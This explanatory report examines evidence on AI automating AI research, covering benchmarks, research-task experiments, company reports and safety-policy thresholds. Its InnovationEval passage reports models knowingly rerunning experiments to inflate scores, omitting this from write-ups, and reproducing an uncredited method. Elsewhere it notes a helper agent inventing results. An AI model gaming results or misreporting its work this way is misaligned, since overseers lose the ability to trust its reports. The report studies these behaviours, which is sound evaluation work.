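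Strong models can be bad at noticing mistakes. Artificial Analysis also measures how often a model that doesn't know the right answer gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. GPT-6 Astra did so 51% of the time at its highest effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor, while factual accuracy rose only modestly. A mathematics score would reveal little about either the weakness or the improvement, because someone who checks proofs in Lean can discard the wrong ones.

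### Mathematics as an indicator

Mathematics scores can help predict other skills even if training on mathematics doesn't improve them. As long as companies train many skills together, a record mathematics score by a general-purpose model suggests that the same model, or the next one, will also be better at programming. The scores are less reliable predictors when a company builds a system specifically for mathematics or shifts its training heavily toward mathematics.

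Comparing scores also works only for skills that someone has managed to score. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for research ideas or strategy, so correlations among existing benchmarks can't show whether those abilities rise with the rest. Most of the benchmarks in an index like Epoch AI's have answer keys or automatic graders, so even a perfect correlation among them could be a correlation among checkable tasks. There is already some sign of a gap between checkable tasks and other work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index both fell short of its standard for employees on real tasks from its own research.

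## Experiments: how AI systems do when set AI research itself

Researchers can also test research ability directly by giving AI systems some AI research to do. In most of these experiments a computer calculates the score, and AI systems now do well on many of them. They did poorly in a few recent experiments that required them to produce a new idea or answer a question that had taken scientists months.

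### Research tasks with a score

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Prime Intellect, an AI company, gave agents a version focused on the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how to adjust the model's numbers. The score is the number of training steps, so lower is better. The agents' starting program needs 3,290 steps, and the human record is 2,600. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 153 runs by 18 models, all working without human help. The best model, Claude Fable 5, got down to 2,726 steps, which closes 82% of the gap between the starting program and the record.

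| Model | Experiments | Days | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 811 | 8.7 | 41% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 292 | 2.9 | 36% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 427 | 3.0 | 16% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 963 | 6.1 | 19% | 36% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 489 | 3.7 | 7% | 8% |

Running more experiments didn't reliably bring more progress. GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than three times as many as Opus 5 but closed less of the gap. Some models seem to have better ideas about what to try, or to learn more from each result, so research judgment matters even when a computer does the grading. The comparison is rough because the runs used different scaffolds and stopped at different times, but the models already differed widely after 24 hours. Fable 5 made half of its progress on the first day and took more than a week to make the other half.

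No model in this comparison reached the human record. But Kirgis and colleagues list an earlier Prime Intellect experiment, from May 2026, in which agents beat the company's human baseline on the speedrun. Whether AI beats people at this task therefore depends on which human result it is compared with.

In an Anthropic experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, AI agents did better than human researchers at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. This task is a stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel and were scored on the trained model's performance. The human comparison was limited, so the result doesn't show that the agents would beat a research team with plenty of time.

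On another test, PostTrainBench, agents have a fixed amount of time to train small language models to answer questions better. According to a note on its leaderboard, someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand to continue each time it stopped early. So even on a task with a clear score, the agent relied partly on a person to keep it working.

The improvements that agents find on such tasks can be shallow. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a program in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model and tests the result. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the changes that worked included adjusting constants in the optimizer and changing the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. Any gain from a new seed is due to chance, because the method stays the same. Karpathy described the adjustments as real, but not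 yet as novel or groundbreaking research. Adjusting constants is still useful, and many small gains could add up.

METR's time horizon condenses results on many software tasks into one number. Skilled people do the tasks first, so that METR knows how long each one takes a person. METR then fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%. One such curve is

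chance of success = σ(β log₂(h/t)),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, β sets how steeply success falls, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in Epoch AI's index. With h = 16 hours and β = 0.7 (both invented for illustration), the model succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks, 67% of 8-hour tasks and 89% of 2-hour tasks.

In spring, Greenblatt estimated a time horizon of a month or more on easily checked software tasks, around 20 times METR's figure, which implies that METR's figure was at least one working day at the time. But a model with a one-day horizon can't replace a person for a day, since it fails at half of the tasks of that length. Most of METR's tasks are also graded automatically, so the horizon is weak evidence about open-ended work. Once models can do most of the tasks in the set, few remain that are long enough to show the models' limit.

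### Rediscovering a published technique

A model can do well on the NanoGPT speedrun by combining many small adjustments, but InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test, requires a new idea as well as a better score. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report early results from the test. They chose a recent paper by human researchers that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique that lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had been exposed to the paper. Each received 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing one.

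Neither model's method came close to SDPO. On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seems to have copied its method from earlier work. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models overstated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look good, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's omitted them. A researcher who delegated the project would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time saved.

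OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.1 before Owen and Bye had finished. The SDPO paper was probably in both models' training data, so for them the task tested whether they could implement a known idea. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. Fable 5 fell short of the original score even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper. The models therefore had trouble with execution as well as invention, even though engineering is supposed to be their strength.

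InnovationEval has so far used only one paper, and it sets a high standard because Epoch AI picked a technique that had worked, whereas human researchers also try many ideas that fail and never become papers. Fable 5's result may also understate what the underlying model can do, because Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis and colleagues point out. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, but that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

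A newer benchmark, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026), similarly reports that five models all fell below its target on 25 machine learning research challenges. The agents had 12 hours and powerful Nvidia chips, and they had to design their own experiments and measures of success.

### Two research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues used no score in their shadow evaluations, published in August 2026. An agent works on the central question of a good research paper that isn't public yet, so it can't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who have spent months on that question, grade the agent's work.

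They used two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personalities of language models. The group behind it, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, wanted to know whether they could break a personality down into separate traits and control those traits by changing the numbers inside the model. The other paper was about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data such as patient records. Such a model can become less accurate without warning when new data differ from old data. The group behind this paper, which included Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, wanted an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed without reducing accuracy.

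For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits, additional GPU credits and web access. People fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline from five days to six and asked for a more readable rewrite, but didn't suggest any approach.

The original authors then graded the results on the conference's scale from 1 to 6, giving the personality paper a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN paper a 1 (strong reject). David Africa, an author of the original personality study, called the agent's experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand".

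Both agents did all of the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their computing setup when it broke, for example when four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed twelve collaborators who know the field well, and nine of the eleven who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The group was more accurate about the final papers, giving a median probability of 30% that one would earn at least a weak accept.

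The agents' first hypotheses were also good and resembled the original authors' early ideas. The personality agent found that training a model on only the style of harmful answers didn't make it behave badly more generally, a result that interested its graders. The agents began to struggle when their hypotheses failed.

Both agents had a poor sense of what would count as an answer. The TabPFN agent tested a few signals inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Nguyen called this a "proof by example" fallacy. The personality agent tested its method on a few hand-picked traits, which made the task easier and the result less interesting.

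Criticism didn't help the agents much, because they weren't creative in responding to it. Each could send its drafts to a separate copy of the model that acted as a reviewer. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision, and every round ended in a weak reject. The reviews included many of the objections that the human graders raised later, but they mixed serious problems with trivial ones. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims rather than designing a stronger experiment.

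Neither agent started over. The TabPFN agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper on why the task was impossible. It could have started a fresh copy of itself with no record of the failed attempts. The agents routinely used such copies for other jobs, but rarely to start over.

Both runs ended with more than half of the model credits unspent, although the agents could check their balance at any time. The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are poor at estimating how much they can do in an hour because they were trained on text by people, who work far more slowly.

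The agents also lost track of their instructions as the days went by. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a limit of nine, and NeurIPS rejects such papers without review. One agent never used the paid review the researchers had given it. On a long project, the scaffold has to compress older material to make room for new material, and instructions from the first day can get lost.

To test whether the scaffold was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol also made no new contribution, and its experiments were again too small. It misjudged its budget in the opposite way to Opus, spending the $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused. Sol did better than Opus in one respect, finding and using data that had changed in the real world, whereas Opus had relied almost entirely on artificial changes.

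Opus 4.8 and Sol had closed 39% and 36% of the gap in the NanoGPT speedrun, so both could make useful progress over hundreds of experiments when they had a score to follow. This comparison is better than one between different models on different tasks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having a score, because the speedrun also started from a working program and didn't require a new research question.

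### How much weight two papers can bear

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also already answered the question in their own way, so they might have undervalued a different approach. But bias can't explain every criticism, because drawing a conclusion that doesn't follow from six failed attempts is a mistake whoever wrote it. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, but they disclose this and published the reviews so that others could judge.

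The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had found no answer, which may have pushed the TabPFN agent toward claiming impossibility. The original researchers had worked for months and used far more computing, but the agents left much of their budget unused, so they would probably have failed even with more time.

The age of the models is a more serious limit. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger ones, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Kirgis and colleagues announced a larger follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5, but these are no longer the newest models either. Some of the failures may become less severe as models improve. In trial runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 skimmed the literature and wrote papers too poor to send to the graders, and turning reasoning on helped a good deal.

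Unlike Owen and Bye, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Five times a helper copy invented or misrepresented a result, and the main agent caught it each time. The findings may differ because the InnovationEval agents had a score to beat and could raise their own by rerunning the same experiment. If so, adding a score to open-ended research might fix some of the problems in the shadow evaluations but bring back the ones Owen and Bye found.

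### AI-written papers in peer review

Other groups have tested AI research by submitting it to conferences without telling the reviewers which papers an AI system wrote. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it as agreed beforehand. The same year, the company Intology announced that its system Zochi had a paper accepted to the main program of ACL, a conference on language technology. People helped prepare that manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

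An acceptance is weak evidence because reviewers often disagree. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers. They disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. For example, if each committee accepted 25 of 100 papers, both would accept only 12 or 13 of the same ones, and they would disagree on about 25.

Because acceptance depends so much on chance, a company that submits enough weak papers can get one accepted. If each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one gets in is 49% for three papers and 99% for twenty. Sakana disclosed that it had submitted three, but a company could submit many and report only the one that was accepted. Published proofs present the same difficulty when nobody knows how many problems the system attempted, except that an accepted paper may also be wrong, since NeurIPS doesn't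 expect its reviewers to verify every line.

### Ordinary work at a research group

Much research is less ambitious than writing a conference paper. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI systems on work that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects, analyzing data and designing graphics. According to *The Epoch Brief* of October 23, they gave six models 11 tasks and graded the output by the standards they use for employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

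The models may have met the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that two thirds of the job is done. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the models it was testing to so little text that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code worked as written, so a test suite might well have passed it, and Astra would have had to check why so many answers were missing to notice the mistake.

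Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts, reused existing ideas and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Still, Fable 5.2 scored 82%, 17 points above the best score in October. That is a big gain for one month if the tasks and grading stayed comparable.

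No model passed any task, but Hong and colleagues had removed a basic charting task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers drop each task once AI masters it, models will always fail the tasks that remain, even as they take over more of the work.

Work that falls short of the standard can still save time if a person corrects it. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated in November that the abilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI was contributing to the research. AI can speed up research this way even if agents fail at whole projects, because people at AI companies still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes. *AI agents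 can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a companion essay to the shadow evaluations, argues that the important question is how hard the remaining bottlenecks are to remove.

### What a proof checker would have hidden or repaired

A proof checker such as Lean would have prevented several of the failures in these experiments. The TabPFN agent was able to build a paper on the claim that no detector could work. Lean would have rejected a proof with a similar gap and shown where the gap was, so the agent would have had to keep working or admit failure. Rerunning an experiment until luck improves the score also has no counterpart in proof checking, because checking the same proof again gives the same result. An agent that judges its own work poorly can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid.

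Other failures would still have occurred but wouldn't have counted against the result. A proof that passes the check is valid even if it ignores a page limit or, like Alpöge's 17 million lines, is unreadable. If a problem has been famous for decades, its importance is already established. In the shadow evaluations, the graders marked the papers down for bad writing and for findings of limited interest, which would hardly have affected a list of solved problems.

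A checker also makes it easy to hide attempts that end too early. If a company runs many copies of an agent on an open problem and most give up too soon, it can still use Lean to identify any proof the others find. Research papers have no such checker, so someone would have to read them all to find the few good ones. OpenAI's October model reported no result on more than 90% of its problems, and nobody outside the company knows how many of those it gave up on too soon. Stopping early hardly matters for a collection of theorems, but it would matter a great deal for a project that used a large share of a company's chips.

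It is less clear whether a checker helps an agent abandon a bad approach and start over. When Lean rejects a proof, the agent learns that a step is wrong, but not that the whole approach is hopeless. Yet most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so the model must sometimes have abandoned a bad approach by itself. One explanation is that newer models are better at this, in which case they should also do better in a repeat of the shadow evaluations. Another is that they do it well only when they get a clear signal that they have failed. The age of the models probably doesn't explain everything, since an OpenAI model had already reached the unit distance result by itself in May, before Kirgis and colleagues published their experiments. But that was one success out of an unknown number of attempts. Giving the same model the same open problems with and without access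 to Lean would help distinguish the two explanations.

AI reviewers might eventually check research papers somewhat as Lean checks proofs. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable judge of research quality could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft in any round of revision, but they can't tell whether it was reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts. One of the outside AI reviewing tools looked unreliable, because it recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports. If developers trained a model against such a reviewer, the model could learn to write papers that get accepted whether or not the research is good.

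## Observation: what AI systems do in the research of AI companies

AI companies use their own models for research every day, and a full record of that use would be the most direct evidence about automated AI research. The tasks come from real projects, the people who assign them need the results, and outsiders can't test some of the models. The record would show how much of the work the models did and whether research went faster, so nobody would have to infer this from the models' skill at theorems or benchmarks.

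Outsiders see little of this record because much of it is commercially sensitive. METR had unusually close access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team worked on it for 11 weeks, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on models, computing and staff. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.

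Most other figures come from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish. They may want to impress investors with their speed. But they might also understate their automation for fear of government intervention, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### What Anthropic reported in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 post by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that as of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their value.

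The fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported comes from a March poll of 130 people on its research teams. They estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Favaro and Clark expect the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

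The post also reports that 76% of employees' sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. A model may overrate work like its own, but a constant bias wouldn't produce a 50-point rise. A change in the kinds of tasks employees give the agent could explain part of the rise.

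"Open-ended" here means that the engineer gives no clear specification and isn't sure what the answer will look like. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tested one setting after another, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Nobody told it where to look, but it could easily tell whether a fix worked by checking whether the jobs still crashed. The 76% is therefore weaker evidence about tasks like the shadow evaluations, where deciding what counts as an answer was part of the work.

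Another test comes closer to measuring research judgment. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers took a detour during an investigation. It showed Claude models only what had happened up to that point and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's. It preferred the model's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April.

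In these cases, the researcher had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chooses badly in one decision out of ten and makes a strong choice in the other nine, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%). A researcher who could recognize the better suggestions would still benefit from them, but a company that let Claude decide would usually do worse.

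Favaro and Clark conclude that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. They think these gaps may not slow AI progress much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. They expect progress to keep accelerating even if Claude never acquires good research taste, as people concentrate on setting directions. Other steps would still become bottlenecks, as human code review already has at Anthropic. If Favaro and Clark are right, Anthropic's research can speed up a great deal without the kind of new idea that solves a famous open problem.

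### OpenAI's claim about Luna and its later reports

In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-5.6 Sol had independently post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. Post-training, the later stage of training, turns a model that has learned from general text into a useful assistant. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card, the document in which a company reports its models' abilities, doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does state that no model in the family reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

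The omission doesn't make the claim false, but a system card would have been the natural place to explain how many attempts Sol needed and how much help it got from staff. According to The Decoder, OpenAI employee Jason Liu later said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training, and that Sol's task was to adapt it to the smaller model and run the job. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two researchers perhaps two extra weeks. Sol therefore did valuable engineering, but it didn't have to invent a training method. When Epoch AI asked it to invent one in InnovationEval, it achieved at most 35% of the gain from the human researchers' method.

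OpenAI published a much fuller account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, on September 6, 2026. In it, the company announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

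Over the previous six months, people had still intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the tokens. A share of tokens can understate how much planning agents do, because an idea worth months of work can fit in a sentence. But OpenAI also writes that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

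A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), came out on November 18. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Inference code is easy to test for speed and correctness, so tasks that are easy to check can evidently still be hard for AI.

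A 25% success rate is still well above the 9% of open problems on which OpenAI's October model reported progress. But a team that needs one particular piece of inference code to work gains nothing when an agent succeeds on a different piece.

### Code, hours, output and pace

Reports about AI use inside AI companies often fail to distinguish four measures: the share of code that AI writes, the hours it saves, the amount of research people produce, and the pace at which AI improves. Each can rise much faster than the one after it. If skill at open problems were already speeding up AI research, the effect would also differ across these measures.

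| Measure | Reported example | What else could explain it | Likely sign of open-problem skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic | AI types what people have designed | Hardly any, since routine coding already makes the share high |
| Hours saved | Perhaps two weeks for two researchers on Luna | AI repeats a known procedure | Less time spent finding ideas and designing experiments |
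| Research output | Fourfold at Anthropic, by staff estimates | People produce more, but less of it matters | More experiments succeed, and AI proposed them |
| Pace of AI progress | 1.9 times the earlier pace at Anthropic, by METR's estimate | More chips, better data or a larger model | Progress speeds up after models get good at open problems |

The figures for Anthropic are eightfold for code, fourfold for self-reported output and about twofold for progress. They come from different months, but they fall in the order we would expect if other parts of the work limit the benefit of faster coding. By Amdahl's law, if coding previously took up less than seven eighths of engineers' time, even making it instant could not have raised the amount of code eightfold.

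If writing code took up less than that, either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now do less of that other work for each line of code. Thomas Kwa of METR uses the eightfold figure to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers work, but others at METR disagree with his conclusion. A less impressive possibility, raised in the discussion of his post, is that easier coding lets a company test more product ideas without finding good ones much more often.

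Using an index of the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models, METR estimated that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but it had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and was 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current speedup. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, progress without its help would be about 1.2 times as fast as before.

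AP (2026) reported the finding as meaning that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's result is narrower, because much of its evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. The shape of the trend is also uncertain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. A larger model produces a one-time jump, whereas AI-accelerated research keeps producing gains.

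The timing suggests that skill at solving open problems did not start the speedup at Anthropic, which began in October 2025. In February 2026, Google DeepMind's Aletheia still solved only 0.6% of the Erdős problems it tried, and the famous results came later. METR also thinks that factors other than AI assistance probably played a larger role in late 2025. Skill at open problems may have contributed since then, but so may better coding and debugging, and a single index of progress can't separate their effects.

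*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), another pseudonymous LessWrong post, notes that the November report shows code per contributor at OpenAI up about eightfold, while the number of experiments per researcher has nearly leveled off. The post treats this as evidence against METR's conclusion, since OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have sped up OpenAI's research similarly.

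A shortage of chips could also explain the plateau. In August, new security rules cut the chips that OpenAI used to train its Astra models by 59% in a week, and work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers seem to have had more experiments waiting than they could run. If so, better ideas would make the experiments more useful without increasing their number, and counting experiments would miss the improvement.

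AI also performs much less impressively on the companies' internal tasks than benchmark trends suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with the length predicted from the models' benchmark scores. The predicted length is 33 times the actual length for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. Real tasks may be messier than benchmark tasks, and the companies may count success more strictly. Either way, an estimate of research speed based on a benchmark could be wrong by far more than the twofold acceleration METR was trying to detect.

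### What data would settle the matter

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, several of them at the AI governance group GovAI, proposed 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research and its effects. Many concern oversight, for example how often AI systems sabotage experiments or whether human reviewers catch the systems' errors. A few others bear directly on whether AI has taken over the research, and companies have published some of the data.

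The cleanest test would be a randomized comparison of people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If mixed teams did no better than AI alone, people would be adding little on those tasks. Chan and colleagues rate such trials as moderately feasible, because they require many skilled participants and a fixed way of working together. They also warn that the results depend on which tasks the organizers choose, since well-defined tasks favor AI and ambiguous ones favor collaboration.

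Time-tracking software could show whether researchers spend less of the day on their own experiments and more on directing AI. OpenAI's November report has a section on how researchers spend their time. The report also covers the cost of agents relative to human labor, which is close to another proposed metric, the share of research spending that goes to computing. A rise in that share is ambiguous, since a company may just be paying for larger training runs.

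A survey about each major decision would give more direct evidence of research judgment. Whenever a company launched a large training run or divided its chips among teams, staff would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made the recommendation they adopted. Chan and colleagues consider this information highly sensitive because it could reveal a company's strategy. OpenAI's general statement that people set its priorities is a poor substitute for these records, because people would still formally be in charge if they approved an AI system's proposals without changing them.

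One measure of the pace of progress is how much less computing each year's methods need to reach a fixed benchmark score. Outsiders can estimate this from public data, as Epoch AI does, but the estimates vary widely and don't show whether people or AI systems found the improvements. Figures on how companies divide their computing between training, experiments and their own agents would help, but in 2024 many leading companies stopped disclosing even how much computing they used for initial training.

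Even complete data could mislead. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do almost all of the research while progress stayed limited by one task that only people could do, such as choosing the overall direction. The metrics would then show high automation without much acceleration. If AI later learned to do that task, progress might speed up sharply while the metrics barely changed. Most of the metrics also describe automation that has already happened, so they would give little warning.

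None of the 14 metrics isolates the effect of mathematical skill. To measure it, a company would need to trace each improvement in a new model to its origin and record whether an AI system proposed it, how many rejected proposals came before it and how much computing it saved. If AI proposals succeeded more often as models got better at open problems, that would be good evidence that the two are connected, especially if the increase were larger than better coding could explain.

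### AI discoveries put to use in building AI

The best-known early example of such an improvement came from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on the company's chips. This made one component of Gemini's training software 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%.

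The total gain was so much smaller because the component accounted for only about a twentieth of the training time. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, a 1% saving equals about three days of ordinary progress. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing worldwide. Such savings are worth a lot of money to a company of Google's size, but they don't speed up research much.

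AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method, which dated from 1969. The saving in Gemini's training came from AlphaEvolve's separate work on dividing up large matrix multiplications to suit the hardware, not from this discovery.

Neither Favaro and Clark's post nor OpenAI's September report describes a mathematical discovery by AI that made training cheaper. Their examples are mostly engineering. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. But Anthropic cautions that Claude's speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is and doesn't represent a speedup of real training.

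The closest case to a research discovery is Anthropic's experiment in which AI agents studied how to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of that gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. The result didn't transfer cleanly when Anthropic tried it on production-size models.

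## Risk thresholds: what AI companies count as evidence

AI companies have to judge how close automated AI research is before everyone agrees, because their safety policies set capability thresholds for it. A threshold can be defined by an AI system's ability, such as doing a researcher's job, or by its effect, such as speeding up AI progress. Solved open problems are evidence about ability but only weak evidence about effect, because the skill that solved them may not help to improve AI systems.

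### How the policies word the threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical, and covers automated AI research under the category "AI self-improvement." Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, sets "critical capability levels" for machine learning research.

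| Threshold | What a model must do | Defined by | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect on researchers | Safeguards, mainly security, before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Be a superhuman research scientist, or produce a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | Ability or effect | Safeguards during development, which must halt until OpenAI has specified them |
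| Anthropic | Compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Effect | A public argument about the risk in regular reports, with rules for outside review |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Have sped up AI progress substantially compared with past rates | Effect | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | Ability | The same review, with stricter security |

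OpenAI calls the superhuman scientist a leading indicator and the fivefold speedup a lagging one. If a model sustained five times the 2024 pace for three months, 15 months' worth of progress would have happened before OpenAI could be sure it had met the speedup condition. A company that wants a warning therefore needs the superhuman scientist indicator, which is harder to measure.

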